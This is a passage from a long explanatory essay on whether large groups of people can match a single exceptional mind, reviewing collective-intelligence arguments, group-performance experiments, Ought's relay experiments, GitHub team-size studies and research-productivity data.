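Yudkowsky argues that some deep problems resist division because people cannot copy their thoughts. The parts of one brain exchange enormous amounts of information, whereas one person has to put an idea into words and another has to reconstruct it. None of Kasparov's opponents could study a position, pass their state of mind to a hundred others who would each explore a variation, and then merge the findings. Skill is just as hard to copy, since each new expert needs years of schooling and no known training reliably produces another Kasparov.

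General relativity is the standard example. According to AISafety.info, an educational site on AI risk, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent the theory where Einstein succeeded. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum post, takes the same example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, along with Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Soares is describing work that seems to need one researcher to withdraw for several years. These judgments are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

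Writing, notation and proof let groups get around part of the difficulty. Yudkowsky remarks that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The obstacle is limited working memory, and a schoolchild can overcome it on paper without becoming any cleverer, because the page holds the intermediate results and our notation reduces the problem to single-digit steps. Two children could even work on different rows of the calculation.

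Writing also lets researchers combine their own ideas with those of earlier people. Einstein built general relativity on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed about sixty years earlier, so even this example of solitary genius was partly a joint effort. In the ten-ingredient example, a good library raises the chance that a researcher can get each ingredient, but the researcher still has to suspect that it is worth looking up.

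Proof helps most with recognizing good ideas. A mathematician can check a proof line by line even if they could not have found it, and can then use the theorem without keeping the proof in mind, as a programmer uses a module through its interface. A mathematical institute can therefore accept ideas from people much more gifted than its directors. Strategy has no equivalent, because nobody can prove in advance that a plan will work against an opponent who adapts.

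But someone has to find a proof before anyone can check it. A difficult theorem may split into ten lemmas, or intermediate results, that ten people could prove separately, yet choosing those lemmas is often most of the problem. Good notation also tends to come from people who already partly understand the subject. These tools help a group spread, store and verify an insight much more than they help it reach one.

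### The case that intelligence is already collective

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He told a Harvard audience in November 2025 that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that individual humans lack, according to the university's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. One of his examples is Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management. Nobody could have taught every worker everything about making a car, but workers who received carefully chosen information about the whole production process could improve their own step in it.

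Weyl thinks groups can do this because they have common knowledge, meaning that people know something, know that others know it, and know that the others know they know. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't realize that the others see it too until a child laughs. In a lecture at Columbia the following month, Weyl argued that groups without common knowledge lose the ability to coordinate, even when their members privately agree. He praised a Taiwanese platform that sorts users by viewpoint and highlights posts on which opposing camps agree. If Weyl is right, some coordination costs come from bad information systems that people could fix.

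Groups also have strengths that the best-of-*N* calculation leaves out. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) lists several, including catching one another's mistakes and averaging estimates. If a hundred people guess a quantity and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by about a tenth as much as a single guess, so the group can beat its best member. But averaging works on numbers, and there is no obvious way to average unfinished theories of gravity.

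Much of the dispute with Weyl is about what counts as superintelligence. Weyl includes any system that can do what individuals cannot, such as a hospital. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence is stricter, and no existing institution meets it. Weyl also cares more about whether a system monitors itself and adapts than about whether it completes tasks as a human would. An institution could be intelligent in that sense for centuries without being able to prove a hard theorem. An older forum post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, reports a related objection from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who thought organizations were not as versatile as people.

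In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) challenge the skeptics more directly by denying that one mind is ever really alone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and thinking together, not from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let people build on knowledge without having to work it out again, and writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could plan beyond a human lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, yet the system, they write, was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

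*Limits to Learning*, an essay based on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, starts from a similar puzzle. Crows, dolphins, octopuses and apes seem to have reached about the same limit of intelligence, yet humans appear to have gone far beyond it despite being genetically very close to other primates. If the difference lies mainly in shared culture, then the one-mind argument understates how much Einstein's achievement depended on the society that taught him.

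Evans and colleagues extend the claim to a single mind. They report that AI reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve by producing something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and check one another, and not just by thinking for longer. They found that strengthening this debate made the models more accurate. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to debate more in this way without being told to.

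This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that separate people can reason as well as one mind, because the voices inside a model all work from the same text and learned knowledge. Their debate doesn't require explaining background or waiting for a meeting. As the skeptics fear, a single mind that can debate with itself gets much of the benefit of a group without most of the coordination costs. In the historical examples, culture let people accumulate results over centuries, which does not show that a larger population could get the next result sooner.

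The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans's work but thinks this argument is hollow. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he replies that groups also have mechanisms that make them stupid, and he cites the falling returns from academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well. He suggests that the forces making groups smarter and the forces making them stupider may now balance, so that neither people nor societies of AI agents would get much further. The AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is evidence against such a limit for machines, but it doesn't show whether human institutions have reached one. Holme says that nobody yet knows which account is right, and he would prefer researchers to stop arguing from analogies with human society, including his own.

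### Could a crowd imitate any mind?

A reader commenting on AISafety.info's article saw no reason why a cleverly enough organized group could not match the depth, or even the speed, of a superintelligence, since many human-level minds could together emulate a greater one. As Bostrom granted in 1998, the claim about depth is correct in principle, if the greater mind follows rules that people can write down.

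A crowd of people would take far too long to imitate even an ordinary human brain. By Yudkowsky's round figures, a brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections between them, and can carry out at most about a hundred sequential steps per second. If all 8 billion people shared the work, each would look after about twelve neurons. At a conversational pace of one utterance every five seconds, they would need more than eight minutes to reproduce one second of thought, even if everyone could absorb all their incoming messages at once.

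Each person would have about 12,500 connections to check at every step. Someone who checked one per second without sleeping would need three and a half hours for each step, and a day of thought would take about 3,400 years. Most neurons are quiet most of the time, so perhaps only 1% of the connections would need checking. Even then, a day of thought would take 34 years, and the eight years that Einstein spent on general relativity would take about 100,000 years.

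The crowd would also need rules to follow, and nobody has written down the rules of Einstein's brain, let alone a greater mind's. Discovering such rules is much harder than following them. In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, an online debate about whether humans can learn anything given unlimited time, one participant doubts that everyone would invent quantum physics if they had eternal youth and a laptop. A society that had the rules of a superintelligent mind could run them on a computer, but it would then be building the superintelligence it had renounced.

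In a more practical version of the claim, people might reproduce a great mind's reasoning in steps small enough for one person to think through, instead of imitating its neurons. The delay could then be modest. This would work for any problem whose solution breaks into such steps, provided that someone in the group can identify them.

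## Controlled experiments on groups solving problems

Pulling a rope is one of the easiest tasks to share, because everyone does the same thing at the same time and their pulls add up. In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Ringelmann measured how hard workers pulled alone and together. One person averaged 63 kilograms of force, three together averaged 160, and eight averaged 248. Each member of the group of eight contributed about 49% of what one person could do alone.

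Psychologists cited these figures for decades from a short German summary, until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article. Ringelmann mainly wanted to find the best way for workers to push or pull a load, and comparing groups with individuals was a side interest. He attributed most of the shortfall to poor coordination, though he knew that motivation might also contribute. The psychologist Ivan Steiner later called such a shortfall process loss. He too blamed coordination, because people pull in slightly different directions and at slightly different times.

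Ringelmann's figures fit the pair-counting model closely. If each additional partner reduces everyone's pull by 7% of their solo strength, people in groups of two, three and eight should pull at 93%, 86% and 51% of that strength. Ringelmann's groups pulled at 93%, 85% and 49%. But the same formula implies that total force peaks at eight people and that sixteen people cannot pull at all, so the decline must slow at some point.

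In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues found that people pull less hard on a rope as their group grows, but that most of the drop occurs by the third member. They tested 102 male students in groups of one to six, using a wooden frame with footrests and a taut rope so that nobody slipped or had to hold up the rope's weight. Pairs pulled at 91% of their solo strength, groups of three at 82%, and groups of six at 78%.

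Their second experiment separated reduced effort from poor coordination. Each of 36 blindfolded students pulled a rope, believing that up to five others were pulling behind him. The others were assistants who grunted and swayed the rope without pulling, so there was nothing to coordinate. The students still pulled at only about 85% of their solo strength when they thought they had two or more partners. Most of the loss in the first experiment therefore probably came from reduced effort, at least with an apparatus designed to make coordination easy.

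Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, named this drop in effort social loafing and measured it by having students shout. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of loud shouting, so they could not tell whether anyone was shouting with them.

| People | Ringelmann's ropes | 1974 ropes, real partners | 1974 ropes, imagined partners | Shouting, real partners | Shouting, imagined partners |
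|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 91% | 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 85% | 82% | 85% | – | – |
| 6 | – | 78% | 86% | 36% | 74% |
| 8 | 49% | – | – | – | – |

Latane and colleagues concluded that about half the loss in shouting came from reduced effort and half from poor coordination. Much of the loss they attributed to coordination is due to acoustics. Sound waves from independent voices partly cancel, so the pressure grows only with the square root of the number of voices, and six people shouting at full strength would each contribute about 41% of their solo pressure. The shouting experiments are therefore much better evidence about effort than about coordination.

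They also fitted a curve in which effort per person is proportional to the number of people raised to the power −0.14. Total effort is then proportional to the number of people raised to the power 0.86, so ten times as many people supply about seven times the effort. A research institute could tolerate that loss, but a curve fitted to groups of one, two and six is weak evidence about an organization of thousands.

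Loafing also seems to depend on whether anyone can tell who did what. In both experiments, people knew that the experimenters could not identify their share of a group's output. Latane and colleagues thought people would work equally hard in groups of any size if someone measured and rewarded each person's contribution. They cited Israel's collective farms, which got 21% more milk per cow in 1963 than the country's other herds, as evidence that sharing work need not lead to loafing.

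### Mapping a typhoon

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) examined a task more complex than pulling a rope, in which coordination could help as well as hurt. The task was one that volunteers do after disasters, reading messages from the affected area and marking the damage on a map for relief agencies. Different people can read different messages, but several messages may describe the same washed-out bridge and disagree about where it is, so someone has to reconcile them.

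The researchers recruited 258 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly assigned them to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Every team received the same 1,567 tweets about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in December 2012. They had an hour, a shared map and chat rooms, but no instructions on how to organize themselves. Pay depended on both the team's performance and each person's active time.

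The researchers scored the maps against a list of 49 damage reports that they had checked. A team's precision was the share of its reports that were correct, and its recall was the share of the 49 that it found. The final score combined the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

People in the largest teams put in roughly 30% less effort than people working alone, even though they knew the researchers were monitoring their activity and would pay them for it. They also shifted to easier work, spending about half as much time classifying damage and more time deleting irrelevant tweets, which takes one click. But they collaborated more, and the average number of people working on each report more than doubled.

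Larger teams scored higher. The researchers saw no sign of the reversal that Brooks's law predicts, though that law concerns people who join late, and nearly everyone here started together. Many members of the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and wrongly thought that smaller teams would do better. The gains seemed to shrink with size, though not by a statistically significant amount, and a score capped at 1 must level off eventually.

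Larger teams could score higher just because they had more people. To test whether working together added anything, Mao and colleagues pooled the reports of people who had worked alone and scored them as if they came from one team. At small sizes, these pooled groups generally beat the real teams, as expected from social loafing. But the pooled groups' score peaked at about eight person-hours of work and then fell, while the real teams kept improving. At sizes of 16 or more, real teams averaged 0.535 and pooled groups 0.348. The pooled groups found more of the damage, but they also accumulated false reports that nobody removed.

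This is good evidence that a fairly large team can achieve more than the same people working separately. But there were only eight teams of that size, and only 18 people worked alone, so the researchers could not build a pooled group of 32. The comparison also put the people working alone at a disadvantage, because their combined reports contained contradictions that one editor could have deleted in an afternoon. That might have closed much of the gap. If so, the task required good editing more than constant contact among 16 people.

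The largest teams also matched the Standby Task Force, a volunteer organization that had put between 18 and 32 members to work on the same tweets for twelve hours in 2012. The comparison favors the experimental teams because the list of 49 included only damage that at least one of them had found, so it left out anything that only the volunteers had noticed.

Teamwork is not always better than working alone on online tasks like this. One experiment used Wildcam Gorongosa, a citizen-science project in which people analyze wildlife images. The experiment's leader reported in Inside Retail's *Teamwork is not always the best way of working* (2023) that coordination costs can outweigh the benefits of collective intelligence. One possible reason is that people can usually identify an animal in a picture without knowing what is in anyone else's pictures, so they gain less from talking.

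### Puzzles that one good idea can crack

Groups solve problems more easily when good ideas are easy to recognize. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) asked people to work out, in as few trials as possible, which digit from 0 to 9 each of ten letters stood for. On each trial, the solvers proposed a sum in letters and received the answer in letters. They then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether they were right.

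A cautious solver adds two letters at a time, but a cleverer one might ask for the sum of all ten. That sum is 45 whatever the code is, so the two letters of the answer must stand for 4 and 5. Few people think of this immediately, but anyone can see that it works once a colleague suggests it. A group therefore needs only one member to have the idea, unlike the Go-playing company, which would reject its best move even if a member suggested it.

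The researchers compared groups of two to five with the same number of people working separately. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. They also did better than pairs. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) reports a separate experiment on similar puzzles, in which groups of three did better than pairs, people working alone, and the best individual of a matching set. These groups did more than defer to their strongest member, so they did better than the best-of-many-attempts model would predict.

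Groups of four and five showed no further gain over groups of three. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, quoted the researchers' conclusion that three-person groups were "obviously a more efficient use of human and logistic resources". If ability follows a bell curve, the best of five people should be about 0.3 standard deviations better than the best of three. The larger groups apparently did not benefit from this extra ability, unless the experiment was too small to detect a benefit.

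Counting trials instead of person-hours also makes groups look more efficient. Three people who solve a puzzle in two-thirds as many trials as one person have still used twice as much labor if each trial takes the same time. The extra labor could be well worth it for a laboratory where each trial is a month-long experiment, but might not be for mathematicians, whose main resource is their own time.

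### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists take as evidence of general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in 699 people working in groups of two to five. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas, negotiation and setting priorities. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 43% of the variation.

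This group-intelligence factor correlated at 0.52 with how well the groups later played checkers against a computer, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In a second study, of 152 groups, its correlation with performance on an architectural design task was 0.28. The factor was only weakly related to the intelligence of a group's average or best member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from pictures of eyes and shared speaking turns more equally.

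If that is right, an institution could gain more from improving how its people talk to one another than from recruiting smarter people. But the factor only ranks groups against each other, so a high score does not show that a group can do something its best member could not. The groups also had no more than five members each.

The psychologists Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta objected in 2017 that group intelligence mostly reflects the members' individual intelligence. They tested 106 groups in three studies and reported that the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

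Later reviews have not settled the matter. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 19 samples with a total of 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor every time they tried, but every attempt by independent researchers had failed partly or completely. In the paper's meta-analysis, the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other group tasks, compared with only 0.06 for the members' average IQ. However, the IQ figure came from just five samples, and earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28. Even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in performance, so neither measure is a strong predictor.

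Another meta-analysis, by Riedl, Woolley and others, pooled 22 of their own studies and again found a single factor, which explained 44% of the variation. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, criticized the meta-analysis for leaving out other researchers' published tests, most of which had reached different conclusions. Their experiment suggested two factors, but it is weak evidence because it included only 29 groups.

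Random assignment also makes members' ability look less important than it would be in practice. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points among individuals but only about 9 among the averages of random groups of three, so most groups in these experiments had similar average ability. An institute that recruited only exceptional people would differ from an ordinary one by far more than that. Until independent researchers can reliably reproduce the factor, it would be unwise to plan an institute on the assumption that good conversation can replace able members.

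Louis Rosenberg and colleagues reported in 2024 that groups of about 35 people scored the equivalent of 28 IQ points above the average individual. The groups, which the researchers call conversational swarms, used software that splits a crowd into small chat rooms and has AI agents carry arguments between rooms. On a test of visual patterns, people working alone got 45.6% of the questions right, and the swarms got 80.5%. Rosenberg runs Unanimous AI, which sells the software.

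Even if the result holds up, the software may have contributed little to it. The test was multiple choice, with eight options per question. If 45% of a crowd pick the right answer and the rest scatter over the seven wrong ones, a plurality vote gives the right answer without any discussion. A fair test would therefore compare the swarm with a vote by the same number of people. Most research problems also don't come with a list of answers to choose from.

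### Ten minutes at a time

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, tested a more extreme way of dividing mental work, which it calls factored cognition. Its researchers wanted to know whether people can solve a hard problem when each of them sees only a small piece of it. The question matters for some proposals for building safe AI and equally for large human organizations, where few people understand the whole project.

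In late 2018 Ought had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay, an experiment Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, using a shared document of notes and the code so far, then handed everything to someone who had never seen the puzzle. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

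The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them, and solved four. The researchers estimated that one programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, 48 hours of solo work should have been enough to solve at least 32. The researchers did not test this estimate rigorously, and the programmers were new to the format and spread thinly. Only 25 of the problems had more than five programmers.

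Players spent much of their time catching up. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. On another problem, a chain of 41 players made substantial progress, but nobody caught a mistake in one line of code. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and no player had time to learn both.

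The relay worked better when someone separated out a piece that made sense by itself. In one problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The next player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Players also began to label the parts of their notes that a newcomer could ignore, and some spent their turns tidying up for later players. Good documentation helped, but someone still had to understand the problem well enough to find pieces that could be solved separately.

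Ought (2020) had somewhat more success with dividing the work of checking an argument. Participants judged claims about film reviews they had not read, and each saw only one step of the argument. People who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance at judging whether it was true. Step-by-step checking did better because it often exposed an implausible step in the argument for a false claim. But participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps. A mathematical proof is easier to check in pieces because its steps leave less room for disagreement.

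### From an hour to a career

Most participants in these experiments were novices working with strangers, and few worked for more than an hour or two. In some ways this makes groups look worse than they would be in a real institution. Mao and colleagues suspect that an hour was too short for a useful division of labor to develop. The Standby Task Force also began as a single team without specialists, and it only formed separate teams for monitoring news, finding locations and verifying reports over time.

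Handoffs also take up a smaller share of people's time when they stay longer. A relay player who spends eight minutes of a ten-minute turn reading the notes has 20% of the turn left for new work. A scientist who needs six months to learn a project and stays for five years has 90% left. Ought's relay was therefore close to a worst case, and its failure is weak evidence that a research institute with low staff turnover would fail.

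In other ways the experiments made problem solving easier for groups than it would be in a real organization. The puzzles had answers that the experimenters or a website could check at once, and the solvers knew that an answer existed. Researchers on an unsolved problem may work for years without learning whether their approach is right. The participants also had no careers or departments to protect, and an hour is too short for people to start putting their subteam's goals first.

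The largest team in the typhoon experiment had 32 people, and the puzzle groups had at most five. These results are therefore more useful for deciding how many people should think about a problem together than how many such teams an institution can run. Forecasting tournaments have followed teams for much longer, but nobody has randomly assigned thousands of scientists to institutes of different sizes and followed them for twenty years. Evidence on that scale must come from records of real projects, where managers often put more people on harder jobs, so a large team's slow progress may be due to the difficulty of the job rather than the size of the team.

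## Does output keep pace with headcount? Software projects, laboratories and whole fields

GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, keeps a dated record of every change programmers make to their shared work. These records cover thousands of people over many years. Researchers can use them to compare a project's output at different team sizes and estimate the returns exponent λ. A λ below 1 means output grows more slowly than the number of people.

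### Opposite answers from the same website

The computer scientist Ingo Scholtes and his colleagues studied 58 popular open-source projects, to which over 30,000 people had contributed more than 580,000 commits, or saved sets of changes. They measured a project's weekly output by the number of characters changed. They counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as a team member, because people who stay away longer have less than a 10% chance of returning.

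Output per member fell steeply as teams grew. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) quotes figures from the study that imply a λ of only 0.14 for characters and 0.25 for commits. Ten times as many people would then change 1.4 times as many characters and make 1.8 times as many commits.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi had found the opposite two years earlier in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (2014). They counted commits and active developers in each five-day period for a random sample of 164 projects. Doubling the number of developers typically multiplied output by 2.5, which corresponds to an exponent λ of about 4/3. The exponent was lower in larger groups, and fell to about 1 or less when more than 30 to 50 developers were active.

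Much of the drop that Scholtes and colleagues found may come from how they define a team member. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, a blog commentary on their paper, points out that a few core developers write most of the code in open-source projects. Each casual contributor therefore lowers the average, even if the core works as fast as ever. Suppose ten core developers make 50 changes a week, and then 90 people join who each make one change over the next 42 weeks. Weekly output rises from 50 to about 52, while output per member falls from 5 to 0.5. Anyone estimating λ from these numbers would get almost zero, although nobody lost time to coordination. Scholtes and colleagues got similar results after removing people who had committed only once, but someone with two commits still counted as much as a full-time developer.

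The 2014 result can also arise without any benefit from working together. If the chance that a contributor makes more than *x* commits is proportional to 1/*x*<sup>μ</sup>, with μ below 1, a handful of people do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The typical output of *n* people then grows as *n*<sup>1/μ</sup>, so a μ of 0.75 gives an exponent of 4/3. Sornette and colleagues considered both this explanation and one in which each contribution prompts others, but did not try to determine which was right. If a few highly productive people explain the result, an institute that already employed the most productive people would gain nothing more from size. More people may also turn up when there is more to do, such as just before a release.

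### What a larger sample and a swap of methods revealed

Both camps suspected they disagreed because they had studied different projects. Most of Sornette's had fewer than 50 contributors, and Scholtes had deliberately chosen projects with more. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) therefore sampled evenly across team sizes. They started from more than 125 million GitHub repositories, removed copies, personal projects and inactive ones, and drew from ten size bands. The 201 projects they selected had over 100,000 developers and 3 million commits, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people.

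Gote and colleagues measured output in eight ways, including characters changed, functions added or removed, and changes in the complexity of the code. People in larger teams produced less on average by every measure. The estimates imply a λ between 0.66 and 0.80, so ten times as many people would produce 4.6 to 6.3 times as much. But team size alone explained little of the variation, and members of some small teams produced thousands of times as much as members of others.

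The loss looks larger when collaboration patterns stay the same. Gote and colleagues held constant the number of teammates whose code each person edited and the share of edits made to other people's code. Doubling a team then reduced output per member by 22 to 30%, a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The unadjusted figures are probably more useful for planning an institution, because adding people also changes how they work together.

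The adjusted figures help explain how a study could get the effect of team size backwards. People who edited the code of more colleagues tended to produce more, and among small teams, the larger ones had more of this editing. A researcher who studies mostly small teams can therefore find that output per person rises with size, even though it falls among teams that collaborate to the same degree, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

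Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested whether the two camps disagreed because they had studied different projects. They applied each camp's method to the other camp's projects and found that the results depended mainly on the method. The table gives the number of projects in which output per person rose with team size.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
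|---|---|---|
| Sornette's original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, using all periods | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues had averaged only over periods with a clear statistical relationship between size and output, which left out many periods when extra people made little difference. Scholtes and colleagues had included the first days of each project, when someone may upload a lot of existing code before many others have joined. Correcting both biases and using all the projects cut the gap between the two methods from 99 percentage points to 49. The remaining gap is too large to treat any single λ from GitHub as settled.

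Any project followed over time has a milder form of the upload problem. A few people often write the basic structure of a program quickly, and more join later, when the remaining work consists of obscure faults and awkward special cases. Output per person would then fall even if coordination took no time.

These studies test only the broad idea behind Brooks's law, because they do not single out late projects. They also measure the amount of code, not its value. The evidence from commercial software is no clearer. Gut and Goldman cite an analysis of industry records by Lavazza and colleagues, who had to discard more than half the data because its quality was poor. In most cases they could not tell whether larger projects were more or less efficient. Larger projects seemed more efficient in Java and Visual Basic and less efficient in PL/I, an older language.

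### Whether modular projects escape the loss

Contacts in real projects don't seem to multiply as the pair-counting model predicts. In Gote and colleagues' data, the number of teammates whose code a developer edits rises with team size up to about 50 developers, then levels off.

Capiluppi and Adams, in *Reassessing Brooks' Law for the Free Software Community*, followed this process in KDE, a project that makes free desktop software. For every fortnight from 1997 to 2007, they linked developers who had worked on the same files, giving more weight to links with more shared files. They then averaged the strength of the paths connecting all the developers. With 50 to 230 active developers, this average was about half what it had been with around ten. They attribute the drop to modular code and regular reorganization into teams.

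Capiluppi and Adams are inconsistent about what happened above 250 developers. In their results, they report that the links were sometimes six times as strong as in the ten-person project, perhaps because some developers worked on several parts and connected the teams. In their conclusion, they say the links were only as strong as with ten people. Shared files are also an imperfect sign of communication. KDE is still good evidence that a project can grow to a couple of hundred people without everyone's work becoming entangled, but Capiluppi and Adams did not measure how much those people produced.

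In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, Scholtes and colleagues compared output per member with how much developers edited one another's code. Among their large projects, SPECS had the smallest drop in output per member and ZF2 the largest. SPECS stores information about more than 7,000 separate software libraries, each maintained by its own small team, so people rarely edit one another's work. ZF2 is a framework for building websites whose parts are much more interdependent, and its developers constantly edited one another's code. Across all the projects, output per member tended to fall faster where shared editing grew faster. This fits the view that coordination causes much of the loss and that modular design reduces it. But SPECS is close to thousands of tiny projects in one place, and few research problems divide so neatly.

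### Counting what laboratories produce

A laboratory's usual products are papers and patents, which are harder to compare than lines of code. *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (Matthews, 2025) reports a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled worldwide between 1996 and 2023. Co-authorship can inflate such figures. If ten people who each write one paper a year put all ten names on every paper, each is credited with ten papers a year, but the laboratory still produces only ten in total. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors solves this problem, but a trivial paper still counts as much as a great one.

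Comparisons between large and small laboratories can also mislead because successful scientists win more grants and hire more people. A large laboratory may therefore do well because of its leader rather than its size. Even if large laboratories produced as much per member as small ones, a funder who doubled the size of an average laboratory might get much less than twice the results.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) used companies' published figures for research spending and growth to measure research productivity, the percentage growth obtained per researcher. It counted "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. A laboratory that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of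 the companies in the sample, by about 10% a year on average. However, growth in sales or market value is a poor measure of what a laboratory discovered, and Bloom and colleagues put more trust in their case studies of particular technologies.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents the main recent challenge, which uses patents. It reports that patents per unit of research input have risen on average, and that a given percentage increase in research brings at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. The ratio of the percentage increase in patents to the percentage increase in research is close to a λ for companies. The link between patent growth and productivity growth has stayed fairly steady, which counts against the possibility that companies have started to patent smaller ideas. The growth that remains after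 accounting for patents has declined.

If Fort and colleagues are right, company laboratories still turn researchers into inventions about as well as they did four decades ago, and the problem is elsewhere in the economy. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article, makes a similar case and attributes the problem to markets becoming worse at turning breakthrough technologies into productivity gains. This would be encouraging for a large research institute, though one that wanted to cure diseases would also need someone to make and distribute the cures. The market explanation is less convincing in fields where researchers can measure technical progress directly.

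### Chips, crops and medicines

Computer chips are the best-known example from Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. Keeping up this pace took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on which spending is counted. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

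| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The crop figures cover research on better seeds. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but their growth rate was steady or falling while research effort rose sharply. If research on pests and weeds is included, research productivity falls by smaller factors of 12 for corn, 6 for soybeans and 4 for wheat. For cotton it rises by about two-thirds, so the pattern has at least one exception. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund extended the method beyond the United States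 and found similar results.

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in most of these fields by percentage growth, which is a demanding standard. A team that adds two bushels an acre every year raises yields by 2% when they stand at 100 bushels but by only 1% when they reach 200. By this measure, the team's research productivity has halved even though it still adds two bushels a year. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher was adding far more transistors at the end of that period than at the beginning. Bloom and colleagues grant that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) say they would object much less to a paper with the revised title.

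The drug figures avoid this objection because Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that American regulators approved. Nine times the effort produced less than twice as many approvals. That would mean a λ of about 0.27 if nothing else had changed since 1970, but a lot has, including which diseases still need a drug.

### What the returns exponent adds

Bloom and colleagues' main calculations assume that λ is 1. One of them, the economist Charles Jones, had introduced λ in a 1995 growth model to allow for diminishing returns from duplicated research, which economists call "stepping on toes". Two laboratories working on the same question at the same time may make the same discovery, in which case the second laboratory adds little.

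With λ included, the rate of progress in a field is

growth rate = α*S*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

where *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level the technology has reached, such as bushels per acre, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further percentage gains become as the technology advances. At a given level of technology, a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress a hundredfold if λ is 1, about 32-fold if it is 0.75, and tenfold if it is 0.5.

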